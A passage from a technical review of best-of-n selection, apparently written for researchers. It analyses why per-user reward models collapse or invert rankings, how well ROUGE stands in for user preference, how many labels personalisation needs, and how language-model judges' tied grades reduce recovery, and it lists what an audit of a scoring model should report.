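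The correlation used for α also seems to give credit for something that doesn't help selection. Zhang and He describe it as an average over each user's prompts, and for the per-user models on titles they report a mean of 0.37 across users. The table gives a much lower figure for the correlation within prompts. Among the users who had not collapsed, it averages

0.63 × 0.312 − 0.37 × 0.266 = 0.10.

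Averaging over prompts can't turn 0.10 into 0.37. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure pools all of a user's candidates, so it rises when the model can tell easy prompts from hard ones. An easy prompt might be an abstract whose key phrase is the obvious title. A user can pass the threshold of 0.1 this way even if the model can't rank the candidates within any one prompt. If this explanation is right, α understates how many users don't benefit from the selection.

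In a more extreme case from the headline results, scores from the plain per-user models correlate with ROUGE at 0.79 overall. If the correlation within each prompt were also 0.79, best-of-n selection would achieve about 79% of the oracle's gain, but it achieves about 10%.

### The population formula

For one user, the approximation from the previous section gives the expected quality of the selected answer as U(n) ≈ μ + ρ·σ·c·√(ln n). Zhang and He extend this approximation to a whole population in three steps.

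1. Separate the collapsed users, a share α. Treat their correlation as zero, so that selection leaves their average quality at μ.
2. Divide the other users' prompts into two groups. A share 1 − β has the mean correlation ρ₊, and quality rises with n. A share β has the negative mean correlation ρ₋, and quality falls.
3. Average the groups according to their shares:

   U(n) ≈ μ + (1 − α)·((1 − β)·ρ₊ − β·|ρ₋|)·σ·c·√(ln n).

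The factor in front of σ is the slope in the table. The oracle's slope is 1. For the plain per-user models on headlines, the calculation is

0.80 × (0.67 × 0.273 − 0.33 × 0.202) = 0.80 × 0.116 = 0.093.

The model should therefore achieve 9.3% of the oracle's gain over random choice at every pool size. On headlines, a random candidate has an average ROUGE of 0.129, and the oracle's choice from pools of up to 30 averages 0.230. The per-user models should then score 0.129 + 0.093 × 0.101, or 0.138, and they scored 0.139. Their best-of-n curve is nearly flat. The oracle gains 0.052 with five candidates, about five times as much as the per-user models gain with thirty. Writing a candidate took about 1.5 seconds and scoring it about 2 milliseconds, so almost all of the computing time went into writing headlines that raised the score very little.

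The global model's slope on headlines is 0.017, which predicts a gain of less than 0.002 ROUGE from thirty candidates.

The inner brackets contain the average within-prompt correlation of the users who have not collapsed. Splitting this average into β, ρ₊ and ρ₋ helps to describe the failures but does not change the predicted curve. A prompt whose correlation falls from 0.05 to −0.05 becomes "inverted", but it lowers the population's predicted curve no more than a prompt whose correlation falls from 0.55 to 0.45.

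The formula can also be used to test Zhang and He's explanation for the product reviews. They attribute the per-user models' poor results there to the 25% of users whose models collapsed. If none had collapsed and those five users had the same average correlation as the other fifteen, the slope would rise from 0.16 to 0.21, still less than half the global model's 0.46. Most of the gap comes from users whose models had not collapsed but ranked their candidates less accurately than the global model did. For Reddit posts, the same calculation gives an increase from 0.22 to 0.30, compared with 0.38 for the global model, so collapse explains about half of the gap there.

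The derivation assumes that the candidates' quality varies equally for all users, but Zhang and He find that it varies less for users whose reward models collapse. These users had less to gain from selection even without collapse, so the formula somewhat overstates how much collapse reduces the population's gain.

### How well the formula predicts the curves

To test the formula, Zhang and He took the product σ·c from each task's oracle curve and inserted each reward model's four measured quantities. They then compared the predicted and observed ROUGE at six pool sizes from 1 to 30. The error is the average difference as a percentage of the observed value.

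The paper states that the error is below 3% across all tasks. The average over the 15 combinations of task and reward model is 2.9%, but five of the 15 errors exceed 3%. The largest is 8.8%, for the global model on headlines. The average over the three models also exceeds 3% on headlines, titles and reviews. One of these models is a per-user model with a variance head, an extra output for the uncertainty of a score.

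These errors look small as percentages of the total ROUGE score. On headlines, the 8.8% error is about 0.011 ROUGE, which is more than the per-user models' whole gain on that task. Zhang and He attribute the global model's poorer fit on headlines and titles to sampling noise around an almost flat curve. However, 0.011 is larger than the standard deviations they report for repeated runs, so noise is unlikely to be the full explanation. Also, one of the six pool sizes is n = 1, where there is nothing to select and the prediction is just the average.

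The prediction of 0.138 for the per-user models on headlines is much more convincing, because a forecast of no gain would have been 7% too low at n = 30. However, the paper gives inconsistent errors for this task and model, 1.4% in the table and 9.1% in a note on the derivation.

The researchers measured the correlations on the same held-out data that they used for the curves, so the close fit supports inferring selection quality from correlation. It doesn't show that α and β measured on one set of prompts would predict the results on another.

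### The same models with other candidates

How global and per-user models compare depends on the prompt used to generate the candidates. Zhang and He repeated the experiment with two other kinds of prompt. One contained a persona, which is a description of the user's style that another language model wrote from 15 past texts. The other combined the persona with similar past texts. The table shows each model's recovery at n = 30, calculated from the paper's ROUGE scores. Negative values mean selection did worse than random choice.

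| Task | Global, persona | Per-user, persona | Global, persona and texts | Per-user, persona and texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | −12% | 24% | −28% | 39% |
| Titles | −5% | 18% | −20% | 15% |
| Abstracts | 7% | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Posts | 11% | 14% | −5% | 29% |
| Reviews | −3% | 26% | 4% | 20% |

Under the other prompts, the plain per-user models beat the global model in all ten comparisons, including those on reviews and posts, where the global model had a clear lead in the main experiment. Zhang and He write that the ranking of the selectors stays the same under these prompts, but it reverses for those two tasks. They report only ROUGE scores for the additional runs, without α or β, so it's unclear whether the same reviewers collapsed again. The 25% collapse rate may be specific to one way of producing candidates.

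The short tasks leave more room for selection than the long ones, although Zhang and He write that long texts have larger gaps between random choice and the oracle. With the persona prompt, the gap is 0.106 for headlines and 0.096 for titles, but only 0.028 to 0.038 for the three longer tasks. With the combined prompt, it is also larger for both short tasks than for any of the long ones. As Zhang and He note, a few words can change a headline's ROUGE score a great deal. The oracle compares candidates with the reference, so it benefits from every such change, while a reward model has to predict the user's wording without the reference.

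### ROUGE as a stand-in for preference

Nobody asked the users in the study what they liked. The survey *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) points out that only the target user can judge accurately whether a text suits them. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) notes that researchers using existing datasets can't go back to the people who wrote the texts.

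The main weakness of ROUGE as a substitute is that it treats one text as the only right answer. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) criticises overlap measures for this and for relying on surface wording. According to *PREF* (2025), these measures correlate weakly with human judgement on tasks with many equally good answers. Ben might love a new pun about the tram, but if it shares no words with the one he published, his reward model is trained to treat it as worthless.

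The reference may not be in the user's own words. The 20 people in the abstract task have more than 1,100 abstracts each, and co-authors probably wrote many of them.

*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ROUGE identifies an author's style. Each of the 636 cases, drawn from eight kinds of writing, gave each measure a reference text and two candidates, one closer to the author than the other. When one candidate was by the same author and the other was by a different author in the same genre, ROUGE-1 picked the right text 69.5% of the time. In a harder test, a language model answered the same request twice, once with a sample of the author's writing and once without. ROUGE-1 picked the personalised answer 61.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

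The harder test resembles Zhang and He's setting, although their candidates are probably even more alike, because the same personalised prompt produced all of them. Much of the variation in their labels may therefore reflect chance choices of words. A reward model can't predict such choices, so a low correlation with ROUGE doesn't prove that it has failed to learn the user's taste. Jangra and colleagues found no single measure clearly better than ROUGE-L, which picked the personalised answer 63.1% of the time. GPT-4.1, the best single judge they tried, reached 67.8%, a lead within the margin of error. A majority vote of five measures, including ROUGE-L and GPT-4.1, reached 69.7%, significantly above the 63.1% of BLEU, another measure of word overlap.

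Zhang and He checked their headline results with a second measure, which they call BERTScore, although it differs from the usual BERTScore. The usual version matches the individual tokens of two texts by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning in context. For English, *BERTScore* (2019) recommends using a large model called RoBERTa. Zhang and He instead used a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to compute one embedding for each whole text, then measured the similarity between the two. This is a reasonable check on meaning, but it can easily miss style.

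In similarity of meaning, a random headline scores 0.372, the global model's choice 0.348, and the plain per-user models' choice 0.362. Zhang and He conclude that the global model's tendency to select worse headlines is not an artefact of ROUGE, and the result supports them. It also undermines the plain per-user models' gain of 0.010 over random choice in ROUGE, because they score 0.010 below random choice in similarity of meaning. Compared with random headlines, the ones they select share slightly more words with the user's own headline but match its meaning less well.

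For the other four tasks, Zhang and He report only how closely the two measures agree. The correlation is 0.66 for titles, 0.45 for reviews and 0.42 for posts. These figures pool all users and prompts, so agreement among the candidates for a single prompt could be lower. The high collapse rates for individual users come from reviews and posts, where the choice of measure is likely to matter most.

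They also list a language model judge among their checks on ROUGE, but did not use it to re-evaluate the reward models' choices. They gave a GPT model the user's history and had it rate headlines from 1 to 10. Its ratings correlated with ROUGE at only 0.10. It ranked the user's real headline 12.7th out of 30 on average, compared with 15.5th by chance, which suggests that its ratings reflected little of the users' taste. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence against ROUGE, and the judge's ratings can't confirm the collapse and inversion rates either.

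## Why scores become near-constant for some users

A reward model trained with squared error gives near-constant scores when its input carries little information about the labels. In that case the lack of spread is correct, because spreading the scores out would only add error.

Suppose Ben's labels average 0.20 for puns and 0.18 for other headlines, and half of the headlines are puns. The labels have an overall standard deviation of 0.10 because chance word choices move each label up or down. If the model can recognise a pun but can't predict the effect of those word choices, it minimises its squared error by giving every pun 0.20 and every other headline 0.18. Its scores then have a standard deviation of 0.01, a tenth of the labels'.

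In general, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the conditional mean, the average label of all cases with the same input. The variance of the labels has two parts:

Var(label) = Var(conditional mean) + average variance around the conditional mean.

R² is the first part divided by the total. The best possible predictions therefore have R² times the variance of the labels and R times their standard deviation. For Ben, R² is 0.01²/0.10² = 0.01, so R is 0.1.

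The correlation between these predictions and the labels is also R. Ben's model is therefore right at the threshold of 0.1, below which Zhang and He count a user as collapsed, even though no model with the same input could do better. It still ranks puns first, so best-of-n selection helps him a little.

This gives a rough test of whether near-constant scores are justified. Scores with a tenth of the labels' spread should correlate with the labels at about 0.1. If the correlation is zero or negative, the small differences between the scores are errors. The collapsed reviewer from the previous section fails this test, with a correlation of −0.31.

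### Small scores and badly ordered scores

Scores that are too small are a different problem from scores in the wrong order. A user head computes each score as a weighted sum, w·φ = w₁φ₁ + … + w_dφ_d, where the d features φ describe the answer and the weights w belong to the user. Suppose Ben's true weights are 2 for playfulness and 1 for brevity. If the head learns weights of 0.02 and 0.01, its scores are tiny but it still ranks answers perfectly. With learned weights of 1 and 2, the scores are large but favour short headlines over funny ones.

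The number of labels affects the error in the direction of the learned weights. In a simple case, the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each label is w·φ plus independent noise of variance σ². The weights are fitted by least squares to k labels, with k well above d.

1. Each learned weight has a random error with a variance of about σ²/k. The squared errors of all d weights add up to about dσ²/k.
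2. The true scores w·φ have variance ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights. The learned scores have a variance of about ‖w‖² + dσ²/k. Their covariance with the true scores is about ‖w‖², because the errors average out to zero.
3. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

   ρ ≈ 1 / √(1 + dσ²/(k‖w‖²)).

For ten features and noise with four times the variance of the true scores, so that σ²/‖w‖² = 4, the formula gives:

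| Labels k | Correlation with the true scores |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.85 |
| 360 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 |

The approximation somewhat overstates the values at the top of the table. For normally distributed features, the exact formula for expected error uses k − d − 1 instead of k, which lowers the first value to about 0.65 and leaves the third at 0.95. With 100 features instead of ten, the head needs ten times as many labels to reach the same correlation.

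A noise ratio of 4 is realistic for pairwise choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one comparison between two closely matched answers gives as much information about their score gap as a numerical label with a noise variance of 4. The table therefore roughly describes a person whose typical score gap is 1 and who picks the better answer 73% of the time at that gap.

A shortage of labels doesn't by itself make scores near-constant. With 40 labels, the learned scores in this example have twice the variance of the true ones. Multiplying them by one half would minimise their expected squared error and leave the ranking unchanged. Penalties on large weights, early stopping and small starting values all shrink scores in a similar way. A user with little data can therefore get scores that are small because of the training method and badly ordered because of noise in the labels.

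A model with only one direction for ranking answers can only keep or reverse that direction. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* tested such a model on real people's choices. In 13 of 1,000 fits, a user's weight was negative, which reversed every ranking for that user.

### Users whose labels vary little

In the study of five writing tasks, the plain per-user models collapsed more often for users with a narrow range of ROUGE labels. Zhang and He split the users on each task into a half with a low standard deviation and a half with a high one, and compared the shares who collapsed:

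| Task | Low label spread | High label spread |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Titles | 13.3% | 0% |
| Abstracts | 0% | 0% |
| Posts | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Reviews | 30.0% | 10.0% |

The headline rates correspond to five users out of 15 and one out of 15, a difference with a p-value of 0.17 under Fisher's exact test. Zhang and He write that low-spread users collapse up to 13 times more often, but that figure comes from comparing two collapsed users with none. Their better evidence is that, on headlines, users with correlations below 0.1 had less varied labels than users with correlations above 0.5 (p < 0.001). For Reddit posts, label spread made no difference.

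One explanation is that when a user's labels are close together, a model trained with squared error predicts nearly the average label for every input. This explains why the scores are close together but not why they stop following quality. Dividing all of a user's labels by ten would also divide the best predictions by ten, leaving their order unchanged. A narrow range lowers the correlation only if the predictable part of the labels shrinks more than the unpredictable part.

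On product reviews, scores may have become near-constant for some users because their labels had no predictable variation. The labels had a standard deviation of about 0.13 for these collapsed users and 0.17 for normal ones. If the unpredictable part had a standard deviation of 0.13 for everyone, nothing predictable would remain for the collapsed users, while the best possible correlation between scores and labels for normal users would be √(1 − (0.13/0.17)²) = 0.64. The modest difference in spread could therefore mean that only the normal users had a learnable taste.

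Other results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. A model with a variance head achieved a correlation of 0.98 on the collapsed reviewer's data. For a collapsed headline user, the correlation was −0.10 with the plain model and 0.78 with the variance-head model. A correlation of 0.98 is surprisingly high for a model predicting word overlap with a text that isn't in its input. But even if these figures are inflated, they suggest that the labels contained a pattern that the plain model didn't learn.

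The ranking term in the plain models' loss may have contributed to the near-constant scores, because it applied only to pairs of candidates whose labels were both above 0.5. The collapsed headline user's labels cluster near zero, so the term would have had few pairs whose scores it could push apart.

The scores of collapsed users were, on average, uninformative rather than reversed. Zhang and He report a mean correlation of about −0.03 for these users on both headlines and reviews. The strongly negative correlation in their review example is therefore not typical.

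A related pattern appears within single prompts. When the candidates for a prompt differed little in ROUGE, the models were more likely to rank them in the wrong direction. Zhang and He report the share of inverted rankings for selected combinations of task and model:

| Task and model | Similar candidates | Varied candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, global | 43.2% | 7.8% |
| Reviews, per-user | 42.2% | 19.8% |
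| Headlines, per-user | 34.8% | 31.4% |

Random scores would invert about half of the rankings, so on posts and reviews the models' rankings of similar candidates were close to random. These inversions also harm the user less, because a bad choice among similar candidates loses little quality. On headlines, candidate spread made almost no difference, so something else must account for most of the inversions.

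### Adapter rank and the amount of data

A model with too many trainable weights can memorise a user's training labels instead of learning a pattern. Zhang and He tested whether this caused the near-constant scores by varying the rank of the adapters. An adapter of rank r changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, one with r columns and the other with r rows, so a lower rank means fewer weights to train.

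On headlines, the candidates selected by the plain per-user models had an average ROUGE of 0.136 at rank 2, 0.138 at rank 4, 0.139 at rank 8 and 0.138 at rank 16. Scores collapsed for 20% of users at both rank 2 and rank 8, and the inversion rate was 32% at rank 2 and 33% at rank 8. Zhang and He conclude that the cause is squared error combined with low-variance labels, not excess capacity. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute collapse and inversion to limited data per user.

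The test lowered the adapter rank from 8 to 2, which probably removed less than a fifth of the trainable weights, so the models could still have memorised labels. Zhang and He count about 4.6 million trainable weights per user at rank 8. Given the dimensions of the underlying language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a rank-8 adapter on the two matrices they chose in each layer has only about 1.1 million. The rest presumably belong to the network that turns the model's internal state into a score, which the change in rank would not have shrunk.

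Zhang and He used up to 3,000 scored candidates per user for headlines and titles and up to 5,000 for the longer texts, with 80% of each user's data for training. Scores can therefore collapse even with thousands of labels per user. But the labels were less varied than you might expect from their number. At 25 candidates per headline prompt, 2,400 training candidates could come from fewer than 100 articles, each with a single reference headline.

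Zhang and He also reduced the training data, but only for the variance-head model on headlines. A random choice scored about 0.128 ROUGE in this test. The second column was calculated by assuming that a user had the maximum of 3,000 candidates.

| Share of data | Training candidates | Overall correlation | ROUGE, n = 15 | ROUGE, n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 0.671 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
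| 25% | 600 | 0.781 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| 50% | 1,200 | 0.887 | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| 100% | 2,400 | 0.916 | not reported | 0.179 |

With a tenth of the data, choosing from thirty candidates improved ROUGE by only 0.002 over a random choice. More data clearly helped, but Zhang and He report no collapse rates for these runs, so the test doesn't show whether the scores became near-constant or merely less accurate. The test also doesn't show how having less data would affect the plain per-user models that collapsed.

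The last step in the table is also odd, because going from half to all of the data raised the gain over random choice from 0.013 to 0.051, while the correlation rose only from 0.887 to 0.916. The final ROUGE score is identical to that in the main experiment, so it may come from a separate run with different settings.

### Accuracy with few labels per person

Other researchers have tested much smaller amounts of feedback, usually with simulated users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tests a method on 84 users simulated by language models, each with two traits, such as a preference for short responses. The method learns a shared set of scoring functions, then estimates only how much weight a new user gives to each. It scored 77% with 5 answers from the user, 83% with 10 and 85% with 20. (The paper calls these figures win rates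 in one place and a measure of preference prediction in another.) A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to perform as well.

Accuracy depends on the number of weights to estimate, as the formula for user heads predicts. Barreto and colleagues compared linear heads with small neural networks of three or five hidden layers, using only ten comparisons from each new simulated user. A linear head on 32 shared features predicted about 70% of choices correctly, while the networks did poorly, probably because they had too many weights to learn from ten examples. The formula doesn't apply to this linear head, because the head has more features than labels. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, which made the task easier than learning from people.

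Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. More labels per person reduce only the part of the bound that comes from variation within each person's data, and reducing the rest requires more people. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is lowest with one label per person. This applies to training the shared part of a model, because each new user's head still has to be trained on that user's own labels.

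Experiments with simulated users can overstate how useful a few labels are. In *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025), accuracy generally rose with the number of comparisons a new user labeled, and eight were enough for good predictions. But the users belonged to only two or four groups, each with its own priority, such as helpfulness or honesty. Eight comparisons only had to identify the user's group, because the model could learn that group's preferences from other users.

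*P-GenRM* (2026) used real people's choices from Chatbot Arena to test a reward model that infers a user's preferences from sample comparisons. Its accuracy was 59.8% with one preference pair per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Three pairs seem too few to describe anyone's taste in detail, so the plateau may have more to do with how this model uses examples than with how many labels personalisation needs.

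Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to make 15 comparisons each, then wrote new answers to suit each person. The volunteers preferred these to GPT-4o's standard answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). However, no volunteer was shown an answer personalised for somebody else, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people like.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* found that, on PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own fitted direction predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen other person's. In its model, each user's weights are the population's weights plus a personal difference. Setting all the personal differences to zero changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal differences also showed no benefit when the test was restricted to the 141 users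 with at least 200 pairs, or to the 37 with at least 250. Removing the penalty on the differences did not reveal a benefit either, so the penalty was not hiding a useful signal.

For new users, the researchers kept the shared parts fixed and fitted only the personal difference, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs. With five pairs, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the population's weights alone. With more pairs, the loss disappeared, but accuracy was still no better than with the population's weights alone.

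The least-squares approximation shows why a few labels can do harm. Let δ be the difference between a person's true weights and the population's. Ignoring it causes a squared error of ‖δ‖² in the scores, while estimating it from k labels causes an error of about dσ²/k. The estimate therefore helps only if

k > dσ²/‖δ‖².

With eight weights and noise variance 100 times that of the personal signal, the break-even point is 800 labels. Below that, treating the user as average works better.

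The same method did recover strong personal preferences that the researchers planted in the data. They split PRISM users into two groups with opposite tastes and altered the numerical representations of the answers to match. With the same number of labels per user as before, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 54% to about 83%, so there was enough feedback to detect a strong preference of this kind. The real personal preferences may be too weak to detect, or the features may not represent them.

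### Users who contradict themselves

People sometimes choose carelessly or change their minds. Suppose Ben would normally choose the pun with probability P, but in a share q of comparisons he clicks the opposite of what he meant. He now chooses the pun with probability

q + (1 − 2q)·P.

Suppose a user prefers a pun to another response with probability 0.9, but records the opposite of his preference 25% of the time by mistake. He then chooses the pun with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, and the score gap that best fits his choices falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Random mistakes therefore push a user's scores closer together, though with enough data the pun still ranks first.

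When a fraction q of a user's clicks are mistaken, the model needs more comparisons to learn the same ranking. For close choices, the mistakes multiply the signal by 1 − 2q and leave the noise about the same, so the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2q)². Ben has to supply about twice as many comparisons if 15% of his clicks are mistaken and four times as many if 25% are.

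Experiments on this problem are scarce. The closest is a test by Choi and colleagues, who trained separate reward models for individual simulated users on labels predicted by another model. In the version with two groups of users, about 15% of the predicted labels were wrong, and in the version with four groups, about 10%. They compared these models with ones trained on correct labels for each group, and with a single shared model trained on predicted labels for all users:

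| Training | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| One model per group, correct labels | 64.5% | 61.5% |
| One shared model, predicted labels | 62.8% | 62.3% |
| One model per user, predicted labels | 58.1% | 55.3% |

The per-user models did worst in both versions. Choi and colleagues conclude that noisy labels make training unstable, and the per-user results did vary between runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points. The shared model did much better with predicted labels, perhaps because mistakes about different users partly cancel out.

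A model produced the wrong labels in this test, and its mistakes are likely to follow a pattern, such as always misjudging long answers. More labels from the same model would repeat a consistent mistake, not correct it. A person who occasionally clicks the wrong headline makes more random errors, so the results may overstate the harm from ordinary carelessness. Choi and colleagues also used only ten users per group and measured accuracy on pairs of answers, without checking whether any user's scores had become near-constant.

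## Prompts on which candidates receive the same score

On some prompts, the candidates get identical scores even though some are better than others. Landesberg measured this for a language model judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to grade answers. A judge outputs its grade as a number, usually a round one, so exact ties are more common than with a trained reward model, whose scores normally differ in some decimal place. Across 5,000 prompts, the judge gave both candidates the same grade in 66.5% of pairs, and best-of-4 selection achieved 21% of the oracle's gain over random choice.

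The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and each had four serious candidates. Llama-3.3-70B wrote three of them, one under different instructions from the other two, and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the fourth. The judge, GPT-5, graded each candidate separately from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. The reference quality scores came from an earlier evaluation project, and Landesberg took them as given.

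At least two candidates shared the highest grade on 99% of a subsample of 500 prompts, so the final choice was nearly always partly random. The reference scores tied for only 16.1% of pairs, so at least three quarters of the judge's ties were between candidates with different reference scores. The judge picked the best candidate on 31.6% of the prompts, compared with 25% for a random draw.

The judge's grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all prompts and candidates, but at only 0.27 within prompts. The overall correlation is a common check, and a developer who relied on it might easily accept 0.47 and miss the problem.

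### Prompt averages and remainders

The two correlations differ because each score has two parts. Let S be the judge's score for one candidate and Q its true quality. Then

S = S̄ + s and Q = Q̄ + q,

where S̄ and Q̄ are the averages over that prompt's candidates, and s and q are the remainders. Best-of-n selection depends only on s.

The remainders for each prompt add up to zero, so the products S̄·q and Q̄·s average out to zero. This leaves two terms in the covariance:

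Cov(S, Q) = Cov(S̄, Q̄) + average of s·q.

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

r = √(B_S·B_Q)·r_between + √(W_S·W_Q)·r_within.

Here B is the share of the variance that lies between prompts, and W = 1 − B is the share within them. r_between is the correlation of the prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation of what is left after subtracting those averages from the scores.

In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in quality. The second term is therefore √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the overall correlation comes from the prompt averages, so a judge with the same averages but no ability to rank candidates would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

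The invented example below shows a more extreme case. The judge gives higher scores on the kinds of request that tend to get good answers, but it gives all four candidates for each request the same score.

| Request | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C | Quality of D | Judge's score for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram headline | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 40 |
| Soup recipe | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 60 |
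| Thank-you letter | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 80 |

The overall correlation is 0.83, yet the selection is no better than a random draw. The correlation can be high even for a judge that gives the worst candidate the highest score. If the scores for each request were 3 and 1 points above the average for A and B, and 1 and 3 points below it for C and D, best-of-4 would always return A, the worst answer, and the overall correlation would still be 0.74.

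Landesberg sketches a proof that any overall correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any level of recovery. Recalibrating the scores of five judges with an increasing function raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by only 0.3 percentage points.

The overall and within-prompt correlations are closer when the candidates for a prompt differ more. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, graded right or wrong, 70% of the variance in correctness was within prompts. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

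The pattern also held for five judges on a shared sample of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation for every judge, as the approximation for normally distributed scores predicts. GPT-5.2's results also show that a judge can give separate grades and still select well.

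### What an audit should report

An audit is a test of a scoring model on prompts for which the developer also has reference quality scores. Landesberg recommends reporting four results for best-of-n selection:

- the within-prompt correlation
- the tie rate, meaning the share of candidate pairs with equal scores
- recovery
- top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the selector picks the best candidate

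Recovery and top-1 accuracy can differ because top-1 accuracy counts any choice other than the best candidate as a failure, however good that choice is. Suppose four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Their average is 0.7425, so a selector that picks the second-best does worse than random choice, with a recovery of −27%. If the qualities are 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.30, the average is the same, but picking the second-best gives a recovery of 94%.

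The candidates in the audit should be as similar as those the system will choose between. Landesberg also had a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Adding these answers to the candidates raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the serious candidates.

The main benchmark may be too easy in this respect, because its candidates came from different models and instructions. In a small test closer to ordinary best-of-n, one language model wrote all four candidates and GPT-4.1-mini judged them. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5.2's grades, but recovery was only 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain because the test used only 24 prompts.

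A few hundred labelled prompts can be enough for an audit. With reference scores for about 500 of the 5,000 prompts, the estimated recovery was 23.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.3% to 29.1%. This is precise enough to show that the judge achieves less than a third of the possible gain.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

A judge that gives two answers the same grade may still be able to tell which is better. To test this, Landesberg showed GPT-5 both answers together and asked it to choose A, B or a tie. The test used 7,000 pairs for which the judge's separate grades were also available:

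| Method | Tied pairs | Correct, counting ties as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate grades | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Much of the improvement came from pairs whose grades had tied. The reference scores favoured one answer in 3,662 of these pairs. The judge now chose an answer in 97.9% of those 3,662, and 78.5% of its choices were correct. Both percentages are somewhat higher than they would be for similar answers alone, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

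Choosing among four candidates requires combining several comparisons, for example with a Borda count, which ranks the candidates by how many comparisons they win. On 3,741 prompts, this raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. However, most of the comparisons were missing, and only about one prompt had all six.

When Landesberg ran all six comparisons for every prompt, direct comparison did worse than separate grades:

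| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate grades | Recovery, all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used about twice as many tokens with both judges. These samples are too small to show that direct comparison is generally worse. GPT-5's separate grades had a recovery of 79.8% on these 40 prompts but only 21.0% on the 5,000 prompts of the main benchmark, so either the small sample is unrepresentative or the set-up differed. The results do show that a gain on pairs may not carry over to larger pools.

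Comparing every pair takes six comparisons for four candidates and 435 for thirty. A knockout tournament needs only 29 comparisons for thirty candidates, but a single wrong decision can eliminate the best one.

To save money, an expensive judge could be used only on the prompts where a better selector would gain most. Landesberg found that the gap between the top two scores did not help to identify these prompts, because it was almost always zero. Asking the judge for a confidence interval around each grade worked better. When a quarter of the prompts could go to the reference selector, choosing those with the widest intervals achieved 26% of the best possible advantage over choosing prompts at random, compared with 5% when choosing by the gap.

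### How much of the loss comes from rounding

Ties explain only part of the judge's poor performance. The judge correctly ordered only 67.6% of the pairs to which it gave different grades. Under the normal approximation, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. Even if the judge ordered all the tied pairs with the same accuracy, it would still miss nearly half of the oracle's gain.

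Landesberg tested the effect of coarse scores by rounding the judge's grades to 20 levels. The within-prompt correlation and recovery stayed the same, so Landesberg concluded that coarse rounding is not the full explanation. The test is weak evidence for this, because the original grades already had only about 20 distinct values. The same test on three other datasets left the tie rates unchanged, which suggests that those scores were already coarse too.

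A simulation with the amount of noise held fixed gives better evidence. Recovery was 57.6% for continuous scores, 54.9% for 20 levels and 40.8% for five, so 20 levels are enough if the scores are well spread across them. The judge's scores evidently were not, since they tied more often than the 5% of pairs expected if 20 grades were equally likely and independent.

Averaging repeated grades can separate tied candidates, but it doesn't necessarily put them in the right order. Landesberg had the judge grade each answer five times on 500 prompts and averaged the grades. Ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, while accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Regrading only the top two candidates when their scores were close achieved most of the accuracy gain with an average of 7.7 grades per prompt instead of 20.

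### When equal scores are correct

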